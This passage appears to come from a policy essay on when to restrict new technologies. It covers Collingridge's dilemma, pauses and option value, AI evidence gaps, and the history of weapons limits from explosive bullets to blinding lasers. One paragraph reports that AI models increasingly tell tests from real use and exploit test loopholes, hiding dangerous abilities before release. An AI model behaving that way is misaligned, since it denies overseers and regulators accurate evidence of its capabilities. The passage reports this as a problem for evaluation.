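Waiting for evidence while people use the technology is best when *c* is below 20, and the pause is best when *c* is above 20. The pause is always better than a permanent ban, so a ban makes sense only when no useful pause is possible.

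The value of the pause depends on what researchers learn from it. If they learn nothing, the government has lost 3. When *c* is 40, the pause needs a 30 per cent chance of revealing the truth to be worthwhile, and when *c* is 70 or more, it needs about 19 per cent. When *c* is below 5, no pause is worth 3, even if it is certain to give the answer, because a mistake is so easy to correct afterwards.

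In the example, if *c* is 80 and a pause is impossible, the government is right to impose the ban, even though four out of five technologies it bans on these odds will be harmless. A government that hardly ever restricts a harmless technology may therefore be letting through too many harmful ones. This holds only for technologies that are very expensive to stop. Even then, the earlier argument about lost credibility still applies, because people may stop obeying a government that is wrong four times out of five.

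The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the general principle in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered whether to develop a piece of land when the development is irreversible and more information will arrive later. A planner who waits can still develop the land next year, and economists call the value of keeping that choice open option value. Arrow and Fisher showed that this value should count against development even for a planner who does not mind taking risks.

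Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman applied similar reasoning to technologies such as generative AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, the technology raises productivity across many industries, but it may be open to disastrous misuse, and an industry that has adopted it may not be able to stop using it. Society gradually learns how dangerous the technology is. The best policy is to adopt it slowly at first, then faster as people become more confident that it is safe. Slower adoption can even be better for a more productive technology, if the damage it could do grows with its productivity.

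Joshua Gans reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) by changing the assumption about how regulators learn of harms. If they learn mainly by watching people use AI, slower adoption delays that learning, so it is generally better to adopt AI sooner and discover problems while regulators can still react. He finds that the case for adopting sooner is stronger when adoption is reversible.

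In the example, Gans doubts that anyone would learn anything from the pause, and he is most confident when *c* is low. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that information arrives over time and worry about cases where *c* is high, so their model and his conflict less than their conclusions do. Whether a pause in AI would be informative probably depends on the harm. Laboratory researchers can test whether a model helps a novice to make a pathogen, so a pause before release could be informative. But they cannot find out in a laboratory how AI will affect young writers' employment, or people who spend their evenings talking to an AI companion.

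### Keeping mistakes cheap

The most difficult case is a technology that is hard to stop and whose effects people can learn only by using it. Collingridge's reply was that decision-makers should treat how hard a technology is to control as partly their choice when they decide what to build and how.

According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge advised people who do not know the control cost in advance to choose the option with low fixed costs. He also favored technologies for which a mistake makes little difference to the final result. He recommended proceeding in small steps, an idea he took from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, and avoiding decisions that cannot be taken that way. This flexibility usually makes production more expensive, because many small units produce less cheaply than a few large ones. In the example, cutting *c* from 60 to 20 raises the value of allowing the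 technology from 2 to 10, so if no pause is available a government should be willing to give up as much as 8 for the extra flexibility.

The same advice applies to limits, because a limit is also a decision that may prove wrong. One member of the committee that recommended the swine flu vaccine suggested making it and storing it until signs of an epidemic were clearer. If the epidemic had not come, the government would have wasted some vaccine, but nobody would have developed Guillain-Barré syndrome from it. According to some accounts, a few officials discussed this during a break and rejected it, because distributing the vaccine would take too long once people were falling ill. The objection was serious, because in 1957 a flu epidemic had arrived before most of the vaccine was in use. Still, the committee never openly debated storing the vaccine, which was the one option that would have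 been easy to reverse.

Nitrites in cured meat are a more successful example. In the late 1970s American officials learned that nitrites can form cancer-causing chemicals in the body. Because nitrites also prevent botulism, a ban might have replaced one danger with another. In 1978 the Department of Agriculture instead required producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. It also helped factories that failed its checks to change their methods. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon had no measurable amount of the harmful chemicals, and the nitrite left in cured meat later fell to a fifth of its earlier level. If the worry about cancer had proved groundless, producers could have gone back to the old recipe at little cost.

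Early limits can be hard to undo. After American regulators began to allow irradiated food again, many consumers still refused to buy it. Genetically modified food met strong public opposition in the 1990s, and according to *The Science Fiction Science Method* some of the resulting mistrust remains 30 years later. Repealing a rule does not remove the suspicion it confirmed or bring back engineers who have moved to another field. Hansen and Tickner therefore recommend planning for re-evaluation from the start. One way to do this would be to have a limit expire on a fixed date unless someone renews it, so that the people who want to keep it have to produce new evidence.

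With AI, some releases are much easier to reverse than others. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it or add safeguards. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), anyone can copy them, and the company cannot recall them. A developer who is unsure can keep the weights private this year and still publish them next year. Arrow and Fisher's argument applies almost directly here. It justifies a delay in publishing the weights of a model whose dangers are unclear, provided that someone studies those dangers in the meantime, but the delay must be weighed against the benefits of open models to researchers with little money.

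### The evidence dilemma in AI policy

Bengio and colleagues call the AI version of the problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect. Policymakers who act too early may introduce ineffective or even harmful measures, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious risks. In its *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI similarly warned that clear evidence may come too late to act on.

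In Collingridge's dilemma, ignorance is the only obstacle to acting early. Bengio and colleagues add that an early measure can become entrenched, so acting early may also lock in a mistake. Collingridge also expected evidence to catch up eventually, but evidence about one AI model may be out of date by the time it appears. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in October 2025 that they had to publish an update because a yearly assessment could not keep pace.

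Testing has become less informative in another way. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed before release. In the example, this makes a pause less likely to reveal the truth. It does not make waiting safer, though, because the same models will be in use while regulators wait.

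In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), an article in *Science*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that scientific evidence should guide AI policy and that policy should produce more of it. They propose acting before a disaster by, among other measures, encouraging companies to test models before release, making them disclose more about their safety practices, protecting outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith, and monitoring harms after release.

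Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell are more suspicious of the slogan. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), they argue that a very high standard of evidence makes governments systematically neglect some risks, because evidence accumulates fastest about harms that are easy to measure and have happened before, and because AI companies control much of the information about their own systems. They add that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s called for more evidence in order to delay regulation. Hansen and Tickner, writing for the European Environment Agency, describe the same tactic and cite leaked documents on firms that recruited scientists to cast doubt on hazards. The agency's *More or less precaution?* criticises scientists who wait for very strong evidence before they accept that something causes harm.

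The history is a good reason to ask who is calling for more evidence and what evidence they would accept, but it does not show that everyone who asks for more is stalling. Bommasani and Casper both belonged to the writing group of the 2026 safety report, and their practical proposals overlap a good deal. Casper and colleagues list 15 regulatory goals, including model registers, independent assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection, that would help governments find and study risks. The disagreement is mainly about what a government should do about a serious risk while the evidence is still limited.

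Casper and colleagues have the better argument about harms that would be difficult or impossible to undo. Rules that produce evidence, including several of the new AI laws, require disclosure but don't limit the technology. Its use keeps growing while regulators read the reports, which may make it harder to control. If control becomes harder faster than the evidence improves, a government can end up well informed about a harm that is now too difficult to stop. Gans's advice to learn from use seems sound for harms that are easy to correct.

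Some developers have already limited their products without conclusive evidence. In 2025 several released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The safeguards inconvenience some legitimate biologists, but a company can relax them in a day if the fear proves groundless, so they are close to what Collingridge recommended.

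Governments and companies can also agree in advance to impose a particular restriction if tests show a particular dangerous ability. Such "if-then" commitments make a false alarm less harmful, because the restriction doesn't apply until the evidence arrives, and they leave less room to argue afterwards about the standard of proof. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe the measures they plan to take as their models become more capable. However, most of these arrangements are voluntary, and Bengio and colleagues found little evidence so far of how well they work. A company that sets its own threshold can also change it, and will be most tempted to do so once a model that exceeds it has paying customers.

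## The case that military value, substitutes and ease of control matter more than timing

The two positions so far share the assumption that the outcome depends largely on the stage at which people act on a technology. Other writers think the stage matters less than whether armed forces want the technology, whether something else could do the same job, and whether a government could enforce a limit or check that its rivals were keeping to one. If they are right, warnings will probably fail at any stage against a weapon that every army wants and succeed against a useless one.

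### Six kinds of technological risk

Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* (UCLA Law Review, *PULSE Symposium 2016*) separates knowledge conditions from control conditions, both of which Collingridge had tied to the age of a technology. Knowledge conditions are good when people understand a risk and its causes well enough to choose a response. Control conditions are good when a government has the technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support to carry out that response. Parson agrees that both often change with age as Collingridge described, but finds that they also vary greatly between kinds of risk.

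| Kind of risk | Knowledge | Control | Examples | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New technology, familiar harm | Good | Contested at first | Known pollutants from a new process | Good |
| Complex system with built-in precaution | Limited | Strong | Nuclear power, airlines | Good |
| Extreme risk from research | Very poor | Very strong | Recombinant DNA, particle colliders | Good |
| Newly discovered way of causing harm | Disputed | Weak | Smog, acid rain | Bad |
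| Harm that depends on how people react | Poor | Weak | Smartphones, climate engineering | Bad |
| Weakly defined technology | Poor | Easily misdirected | AI, nanotechnology | Bad |

The first row is a problem for Collingridge's argument, because control can become easier as the technology spreads. Parson thinks that people who want to limit a familiar pollutant usually fail in their first attempt or two. But as the number of cars or chimneys grows, it gets harder to claim that the pollution is too small to matter, and engineers show that they can reduce it at moderate cost.

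Nuclear power is a more surprising success, since Collingridge thought it fitted his dilemma better than any other technology. Parson cites estimates that the Chernobyl accident of 1986 killed about 35 people soon afterwards and will kill about 4,000 through cancer, while American coal power killed about 13,200 people in 2010 alone. Although nobody can fully calculate how a reactor might fail, engineers can add several layers of protection, a small number of competent organisations run the plants, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules. Collingridge and Parson can both be right, because Collingridge was worried about how hard it is to change course and Parson is counting deaths, and a country can be stuck with an expensive reactor that never hurts anyone. Parson also warns that a few decades may be too short to judge rare disasters, and that nuclear waste and the diversion of material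 to weapons still lack comparable safeguards.

Research risks are the least understood and the easiest to control. Parson gives three examples: recombinant DNA in the early 1970s, experiments to make lethal flu viruses spread between mammals, and particle colliders that a few experts feared might destroy the Earth. Experts could not agree on whether the dangers were real, and comparisons with better-known processes gave only weak upper limits on the probability of disaster. But research depends heavily on public money, so funding agencies can attach conditions to it or withdraw it, and private laboratories tend to follow their lead. Researchers also belong to small, close networks where they can debate a danger in technical detail. In the two biological cases, researchers observed a moratorium while experts assessed the risk. The colliders needed no moratorium because they took so long to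 build.

Parson admits that these cases may have turned out well by luck. If the experts knew too little to estimate the risks, their assessments were largely a formality and going ahead was a gamble. That gives us reason to doubt that the research was safe, but not that people could have stopped it.

The risks that governments managed badly have less in common with each other. Parson expects a newly discovered way of causing harm to be a better predictor of difficulty and delay than a new technology. When the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit worked out in the 1950s how car exhaust produced smog, Los Angeles was already full of cars. Such discoveries are uncertain at first, so honest scientific doubt mixes with the self-interest of firms whose products are threatened, and the remedy may need new laws. As in Collingridge's dilemma, the trouble comes from learning about the harm late.

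In the fifth group, the harm depends on how people use or respond to the technology. A ban on smartphones to protect drivers would take a useful device away from everyone else, so governments have to regulate behaviour instead. Behaviour is harder to monitor, and regulating it raises questions of liberty.

Parson puts AI in the last group because its name covers many methods and uses with different dangers, so people argue about "AI" as if it were one thing. A law written for AI as a whole may catch harmless software and miss something dangerous, and a small technical change may be enough to escape it. Researchers used such changes to avoid clumsy laws against cloning and stem-cell research. In 2019 Parson, Re and colleagues repeated this judgement about AI in *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, adding that its methods have fuzzy boundaries with each other and with other fields.

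Narrower rules reduce this problem. *Architecture Without an Architect?* reviews a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, who doubts that governments can usefully ban AI techniques, since many have both civilian and military uses. He would rather regulate capabilities, meaning what a system can do. A ban on AI in the command of nuclear weapons, for example, does not require anyone to define AI research.

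### What makes states give up a weapon

Arms-control writers reach a similar view from different evidence. *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) and *The Killer Robots Are Here* (Crootof, 2015) both look through the history of weapons limits for traits that the successful ones share. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) revises their lists and sorts the factors into desirability and feasibility. Desirability is how much states want a limit, which depends on a weapon's military value and how horrible it seems. Feasibility is whether a limit could work in practice.

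| Factor | Watts | Crootof | Scharre and Lamberth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Effectiveness | The weapon is ineffective | Military value |
| Substitutes | Not separate | Other means to the same end | Part of military value |
| Suffering and civilian harm | Wounds that doctors can treat | Unnecessary suffering; indiscriminate effects | Part of horribleness |
| Threat to the existing order | Disruptiveness | Not listed | Part of horribleness |
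| Public opinion | Notoriety | Public concern and campaigns | Not separate |
| A clear rule | Not listed | A clear and narrow ban | Clarity |
| Earlier rules | Not listed | Prior regulation | Earlier successes help |
| Cooperation between states | Not listed | Sufficient commitment | Number of states needed; ability to comply and to verify |
| Timing | Novelty; deployment | Not listed | Time affects all the others |

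Almost everyone who writes about limits on weapons puts military value first. Watts divides it into access to enemies whom other weapons cannot reach and the capacity to win a battle or a war. Incendiary weapons provide access, because burning liquid gets into trenches and bunkers, and armies may still lawfully use them on enemy soldiers despite long campaigns against these weapons. Nuclear weapons may win wars. Scharre and Lamberth point out that states have kept them while mostly giving up gas, although nuclear weapons are plainly more horrible.

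States may lose little by limiting a technology if they have a substitute for it. They could ban lasers that permanently blind people partly because lasers that temporarily dazzle them serve much the same purpose. Crootof finds that most failed bans concerned weapons that were both extremely effective and, at the time, the only way to achieve some goal.

However, most states refrain from using gas despite its military value. Even the threat of gas forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this restraint partly to revulsion and partly to fear of retaliation in kind. They think this fear restrains armies in wartime far more than a treaty's legal status does.

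Only two of Watts's six criteria concern timing, and the evidence on the first, novelty, is mixed. Early in the twentieth century, states accepted limits on aerial bombardment and on chemical and biological weapons while these were new, but they resisted early limits on submarines and, later, on nuclear weapons. Armed forces also tend to accept a new weapon that resembles an old one, as a missile resembles a shot from a catapult, and to distrust one with no precedent. Military leaders may therefore support an early warning about a very unfamiliar weapon.

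His other criterion is deployment, meaning how far armed forces have acquired a weapon and built it into their operations. Watts finds that states are "somewhat tolerant" of limits on weapons they have not deployed. They resist bans on widely deployed weapons, but not forever. Campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions began around 1970 and eventually produced treaties, although the United States, Russia and China have been especially reluctant to accept a ban. Watts calls the link between deployment and tolerance "tenuous". He mentions timing by name only in his closing qualifications, alongside the personalities of the people involved.

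Crootof's eight factors do not include timing, and she does not weight them. Later in 2015, in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, she merged her list with Watts's into twelve conditions that favour a ban. One is that no state has already integrated the weapon into its armed forces.

Scharre and Lamberth give time a larger role, as the factor that "undergirds all the rest", but they do not think it always favours acting early. In some ways a new weapon is easier to limit, because no armed service depends on it yet and no officers are lobbying to keep it. But nobody knows how useful or how horrible it will be, and governments may refuse to give up something that might win a war. Early rules also tend to get technical details wrong, so Scharre and Lamberth recommend basing them on what a weapon is meant to do, which is less likely to change than how it works.

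Uncertainty about a weapon's value can be enough to prevent an early limit. In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) applied his criteria to weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. He found some traits that favored a limit and others that worked against one, but thought states were unlikely to agree to a meaningful treaty soon, especially because they did not know how effective the weapons would be. A government that does not know what it would give up has a reason to wait, even when it has little to lose so far.

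AI is hard to control because many states and firms can use it, and because "no AI" is a much less clear rule than "no gas". Scharre and Lamberth add that a missile with banned software may look exactly like one without it, and that a state could change the software as soon as inspectors left. The legal scholar Lena Trabucco calls AI weapons "too diffuse to ban outright". But Scharre and Lamberth see more hope for limits on particular military uses, or on things that outsiders can observe, such as the size of an armed drone or access to the specialised chips that AI runs on.

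### Two problems with learning from past cases

States may agree quickly to give up weapons that they don't want, and then keep their promise for the same reason. So if historians found that early limits on weapons last longer than late ones, that wouldn't by itself show that acting early works. Low military value could explain both the early agreement and the lasting compliance, a problem that statisticians call confounding.

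An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Of 100 limits, half are on useful weapons and half are on weapons of little use. Limits on the useful weapons last in 20 per cent of cases and limits on the others in 90 per cent, regardless of timing. The only other assumption is that states tend to limit the less useful weapons first.

| | Weapons of little use | Useful weapons | All weapons |
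|---|---|---|---|
| Early limits that last | 36 of 40 | 2 of 10 | 38 of 50 (76%) |
| Late limits that last | 9 of 10 | 8 of 40 | 17 of 50 (34%) |

Early limits look more than twice as successful, even though timing has no effect at all. Comparing weapons of similar military value would solve this problem, but it is hard to do because experts disagree about military value. Watts thinks that chemical weapons never offered enough advantage to count as effective. Crootof thinks that they have proved useful in many situations, and that the ban on them is impressive for that reason. The reasoning can also become circular. If armies stop using a weapon, people may conclude that it was never much good, and then cite its uselessness to explain why armies stopped.

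The other problem is selection bias, which probably hides successes. A weapon that was proposed and dropped leaves less evidence than one that armies used, perhaps only a few pages in an archive that may still be secret. Maas has collected a long list of technologies that people delayed or abandoned, and he suspects that it is incomplete. The physicist Edward Teller planned a nuclear bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon, even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed. States started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. In England, inventors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

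Historians who study only weapons that reached the battlefield will therefore underestimate how often people stop early. But Maas's list is weaker evidence about warnings. Many of the projects ended because they cost too much, because officials were fighting each other or because another technology met the same need. He finds only a few cases in which concern about risks, treaty commitments, a country's reputation or public pressure was decisive. A cancelled project is evidence for early warnings only if a warning helped to cancel it, and the surviving records often don't show why a government lost interest.

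Maas also identifies features that made it easier for a single country to hold back. Often the technology took a long time to develop, with an uncertain reward and nothing profitable to sell along the way. In other cases one institution controlled the whole project, or the public disliked the idea. He finds these features weak or absent in AI. Developers can sell each model while they work on the next one, and if one laboratory stops, several others continue. AI also lacks many of the features that helped countries agree on joint bans. Maas still thinks people are too pessimistic about restraint, but the features he lists are more grounds for hope about technologies unlike AI.

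### How time changes the other factors

Someone who favours early warnings can accept most of this and still argue that timing matters. In *Banning Autonomous Killing*, a chapter in favour of a ban on autonomous weapons, O'Connell argues that restrictions tend to be harder to obtain once a technology is in use. This would be true even if military value, substitutes and the number of users decided every case, because all three can change while people wait.

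As a technology matures, more people usually have to cooperate to control it. The research risks Parson describes were easy to control because a few laboratories did the work with public money, which is most likely when a technology is young. By 2016 companies were starting to sell gene-editing kits for about $200, and enthusiasts expected thousands of hobbyists to design microbes at home. Parson thought that governments could then either intervene earlier in research or "give up, ride the wave" and hope. So although he attributes past successes to the kind of risk involved, he recommends early intervention in some high-stakes technologies, with rules that governments can tighten or loosen as they learn more.

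Dependence also grows, and it can affect several factors at once. Crootof makes this argument about autonomous weapons, which she says several armed forces already had by 2015. In use, the weapons had proved effective where a human would react too slowly and irreplaceable for some jobs, and they had caused no great public outcry. By her own criteria, each of these findings made a ban less likely. She concluded that states should regulate the weapons instead, and soon, because "the window of opportunity is closing". Deployment therefore matters more than its place as one condition in a list of twelve suggests.

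The availability of substitutes is less predictable. Armed forces that adopt a weapon may lose the skills and equipment they used before, which makes the weapon harder to give up. But chemists may invent a replacement for a harmful product, and then a late warning has a better chance of limiting it than an early one. People who argue for early action tend to mention only the first possibility.

These changes make confounding harder to correct. Historians should allow for what a weapon could do from the beginning, because that could also explain why an early limit succeeded. But if they also compare only weapons with equally many users and equally dependent armies, they remove the changes through which delay makes limits less likely to last. In the invented example, suppose that 20 of the 40 useful weapons with late limits had been of little use ten years earlier. At the rates in the table,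 early limits on those 20 would have lasted in 18 cases, and late limits in only 4. Timing would then matter a great deal, even though military value still explained every outcome.

That calculation assumes that a limit survives when the weapon improves, which may not be true. Crootof notes that states were fairly willing to ban bombing from balloons, but much less willing to ban bombing from the air once they had aeroplanes. A fair test of timing would compare weapons that looked equally promising at the start, some with early limits and some without, and follow them until armies knew what the weapons could do.

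## Do weapons limits agreed before use last longer than limits agreed after?

States have occasionally limited a weapon before it did much harm. A 2025 article in *International Affairs* studies three attempts at ex ante regulation, which means legal efforts to control a weapon that does not exist yet or that armies have not used extensively. The three attempts concerned explosive bullets, bombing from the air and blinding lasers. Such efforts are rare, so there were few cases to choose from. The article concludes that acting early is worthwhile even when the first rules fail, because they make later rules easier to agree on.

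### Explosive bullets, 1868

In the 1860s armies had a bullet that exploded when it hit something hard, such as an ammunition wagon. By 1867 designers had modified it to explode in softer things too, including people, causing agonising wounds. The Russian government offered to give up these bullets if other states did the same, and called a conference in 1868. The resulting St Petersburg Declaration banned explosive projectiles lighter than 400 grams in wars between its 19 signatories.

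The motives behind the ban on explosive bullets were mixed. Russia had suffered 256,000 casualties in the Crimean War, but it may also have wanted to stop other armies from adopting the bullets widely. Britain relied on technology to make up for its small army, and insisted that the ban apply only between signatories, which left British troops free to use the bullets in the colonies.

In the 1890s the British found that their new rifle made small wounds that rarely killed at once, so a munitions factory at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, began to make a bullet that expanded inside the body. The bullet did not explode, so the declaration did not cover it. But when critics raised the matter in Parliament in 1898, the government found it hard to deny that the bullet broke the spirit of the declaration.

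The following year a peace conference at The Hague banned expanding bullets too. The British delegate objected that "savages" kept charging after ordinary bullets had hit them. Other delegations were enthusiastic about the ban, partly because they expected it to hurt mainly Britain. By 1907 Britain had accepted it to protect its reputation, although some officers still wanted the bullets.

Bullets are the article's best example. The states that agreed to the 1868 rule did not anticipate the next invention, but in 1899 the chairman of the discussions could point out that Britain had already approved very similar language.

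### Bombing from the air, 1899 to 1977

The same 1899 conference banned dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons, which were then very inaccurate. The delegates limited the ban to five years because they expected steerable, more accurate balloons soon. As a result, campaigners had to win support for the ban again just as aircraft were becoming useful.

The 1899 ban on bombing from balloons failed in 1907, when too few of the major powers ratified its renewal. France, Germany and Italy had turned against it because each believed its progress in aeronautics would give it an advantage. Britain had refused to ratify the ban in 1899, when Lord Wolseley hoped that bombs from balloons would compensate for a lack of soldiers, but by 1907 it supported a ban because it feared that aircraft would threaten its supremacy at sea. Expecting a weapon to be useful can therefore lead states to support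 a limit as well as oppose one, because some expect the weapon to be most useful to their rivals.

The 1907 conference agreed to forbid attacks on undefended towns "by whatever means", which covered aircraft. In November 1911, during Italy's war with the Ottoman Empire, an aeroplane dropped bombs in combat for the first time. By the end of the First World War, all the major belligerents had bombed enemy cities.

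Two further attempts failed between the wars. In 1923 a commission of jurists drafted the Hague Rules of Air Warfare, which prohibited bombing to terrorise civilians, but the powers concerned never adopted them. At the World Disarmament Conference of 1932–34, the United States proposed abolishing bombers, but some delegates objected that this would achieve little while countries still had civil aircraft. In the Second World War, air forces could bomb on an enormous scale but could not reliably hit military targets without also hitting what was around them. States did not formally agree on rules for attacking targets on land from the air until they adopted Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions in 1977, 78 years after the ban on bombing from balloons.

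### Blinding lasers, 1986 to 1995

Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide weapons when Sweden and Switzerland began to worry that someone would build one to blind soldiers. In 1986 they drafted a resolution against such weapons for an international Red Cross conference. They argued that blinding caused unnecessary suffering, which the laws of war already prohibited. Most governments had not heard of the research on blinding lasers and thought the weapons were science fiction.

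The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) spent the next few years consulting experts and holding meetings. Human Rights Watch and organisations for the blind joined the campaign. In early 1995, manufacturers advertised two laser weapons that could be used against people's eyes, and many governments stopped being indifferent. The US Department of Defense cancelled its research programme and supported a ban, though it later added that the ban should not cover accidental injuries from other lasers. In October 1995, states added a protocol on blinding lasers to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon.

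No army has fielded a blinding laser since, although many could build one. Scharre and Lamberth think this is partly because the protocol is so narrow. It covers only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, so armies give up little else by obeying it. They also find the reasoning behind the ban strange, because it forbids soldiers from blinding people they may lawfully kill.

Sweden and Switzerland warned about blinding lasers when the weapon was hardly more than an idea, but they got a limit only after companies had something to sell. Neil Renic, who studies the regulation of weapons, applied Collingridge's dilemma to autonomous weapons in an essay for the ICRC (2019). In *New Blog post*, Renic argues that the best opportunity for a limit is likely to come at the moment of "viability", when people expect a battle-ready version soon. Blinding lasers fit this well, because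 by 1995 the danger was believable but no army depended on them. The nine years of apparently fruitless work before that were useful because campaigners had their evidence and legal arguments ready when governments started to listen.

### Why outrage is hard to create in advance

Campaigners against a weapon often rely on what the *International Affairs* article calls *normative shock*, the public outrage that follows when people see what a weapon does. This outrage draws attention to the weapon, supports warnings that people had ignored, and makes it embarrassing for a government to defend the weapon. It can also show that the weapon breaks existing rules or that those rules don't cover it.

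Before anyone has used a weapon, there are no victims to show the harm it does. A government that wants the weapon can dismiss the danger as hypothetical, and may sincerely believe it is. When delegates at The Hague discussed shells filled with poison gas in 1899, the American naval delegate Alfred Mahan objected that nobody had yet built one, so nobody could prove they were inhumane. He was right that there was no evidence yet, but 16 years later armies were using gas on a large scale.

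Campaigners have tried to solve this problem by comparing the new weapon with an old one that people already hate. The ICRC's 1994 pamphlet *Blinding weapons: gas 1918 … lasers 1990s?* recalled the soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Campaigners also pointed out that no country still blinded criminals as a punishment, though many still executed them. The political scientist Richard Price calls this technique grafting, because it attaches a new prohibition to an established one. It requires some care, because people who exaggerate a danger nobody has seen are easy to accuse of scaremongering.

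The campaign against landmines already had evidence of harm. By the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries, according to Scharre and Lamberth, and they had killed thousands of civilians. Six organisations started a joint campaign for a ban in 1992, and 122 countries signed one in 1997. Cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, left similar evidence. The United States and Britain reportedly dropped about 380,000 of these bombs during the Kosovo war. If only 5 per cent failed to explode, nearly 20,000 remained on the ground.

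Still, shock does not guarantee a limit. German and Italian aircraft bombed the Basque town of Guernica in 1937, causing intense outrage, but within a few years the countries that had expressed it were bombing cities themselves. European governments had also bombed rebellious colonies with little protest at home. People's shock depends on who the victims are, and a government that believes it is fighting for survival may ignore that shock.

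The 1868 declaration also did not need much public outrage, because diplomats and officers only had to persuade each other. Campaigners today usually have to persuade voters as well, so the lack of victims when an early warning is given may be a bigger handicap now than it was then.

### Do failed early rules help later ones?

The *International Affairs* article recommends judging every early rule both by whether it controlled the weapon and by whether it helped people agree on later rules. States rarely abandon a subject once they have begun to regulate it. A failed rule leaves behind definitions, arguments and promises that campaigners can reuse. On this view, the balloon ban of 1899 was a first step towards the protocol of 1977.

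Bombing is the hardest test of this idea, with weaker evidence than for bullets. The early rules still seem to have influenced what governments felt they had to say. When France first bombed German factories on a large scale in 1915, it explained that the factories were producing poison gas. The League of Nations cited the unadopted 1923 rules when it condemned the bombing of Spain and China in the 1930s. Several states promised at the start of the Second World War not to target civilians from the air. In 1963 a Tokyo court treated the 1923 rules as customary international law when it considered the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

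However, nearly all of this evidence concerns justifications. France gave a reason for its raid but still carried it out, the League's condemnation did not stop the bombing of Spain or China, and the promises of 1939 did not last. The court gave its opinion 18 years after the bombs fell. These examples do not show that early rules saved anyone from bombing before 1945.

Another, simpler explanation for the 1977 protocol is the Second World War. Bombing had killed hundreds of thousands of civilians, and governments might have wanted new rules afterwards even without the 1899 declaration on balloons. The article shows that the same ideas persisted, but to show that the early rules mattered, a historian would need evidence that they changed the protocol's text or persuaded a reluctant government to accept it.

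States banned poison gas in 1899, but armies used it anyway in the First World War, and states agreed a broader ban in 1925. Price argues that the norm against gas survived the war because the 1899 ban had already made it law. That may be right, but the large number of soldiers gassed in the war probably did more than the earlier ban to persuade states to agree the new one.

A failed rule may well help the next one, but this is not a special advantage of acting early, since late rules can do the same. In 1980 states agreed to keep mines away from civilians or to fence and mark the minefields. Many armies ignored these rules, and some deliberately used mines against civilians. At a further conference in 1995, only 14 countries supported a ban. Frustrated by both failures, campaigners and sympathetic governments wrote their own treaty.

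An early rule starts the process sooner, and the rule on bullets shows that this can matter. But 70 years passed between the rule on undefended towns and the 1977 protocol, so an early rule may do little for people who are bombed in the meantime.

### A count of sixteen limits

Three cases cannot show whether early limits generally last longer. Scharre and Lamberth list many more attempts at arms control, with a short verdict on each, but they do not sort them by timing. The table below sorts 16 of these attempts by whether states agreed the limit before or after armies had used the weapon, and uses Scharre and Lamberth's verdicts. A limit counts as "held" if they call it successful, even with exceptions. The 1868 declaration counts as held because they judge that armies kept to its spirit.

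| Timing | Limit | Verdict in 2022 | Held? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | Explosive bullets, 1868 | Overtaken by technology, respected in spirit | Yes |
| Before use | Gas shells, 1899 | Failed in the First World War | No |
| Before use | Explosives from balloons, 1899 and 1907 | Short-lived | No |
| Before use | Bombing of undefended cities, 1907 | Failed | No |
| Before use | Weapons in Antarctica, 1959 | Successful | Yes |
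| Before use | Weapons of mass destruction in space, 1967 | Successful | Yes |
| Before use | Weapons on the Moon, 1967 | Successful | Yes |
| Before use | Nuclear weapons on the seabed, 1971 | Successful | Yes |
| Before use | Blinding lasers, 1995 | Successful | Yes |
| After use | Expanding bullets, 1899 | Successful on the battlefield | Yes |
| After use | Chemical and bacteriological weapons, 1925 | Largely successful in the Second World War | Yes |
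| After use | Submarine attacks, 1907, 1930 and 1936 | Collapsed in war | No |
| After use | Landmines (rules on use), 1980 | Unsuccessful | No |
| After use | Chemical weapons, 1993 | Generally successful | Yes |
| After use | Landmines (ban), 1997 | Generally successful | Yes |
| After use | Cluster munitions, 2008 | Generally successful | Yes |

Six of the nine early limits held (67 per cent), as did five of the seven late ones (71 per cent). With so few cases, that gap is too small to be meaningful.

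The table leaves out caps on the number of weapons and agreements not to export them, since neither has much to do with first use. It also leaves out proposals for a total ban on submarines, which states never ratified. A wider count could add undetectable fragments, neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons to the early group. The late group could gain poison, saw-backed bayonets, biological weapons, incendiary weapons and the use of the environment as a weapon. All of these added limits held except the rules on incendiary weapons, which had mixed results. Limits would then have held in 9 of 12 cases in each group.

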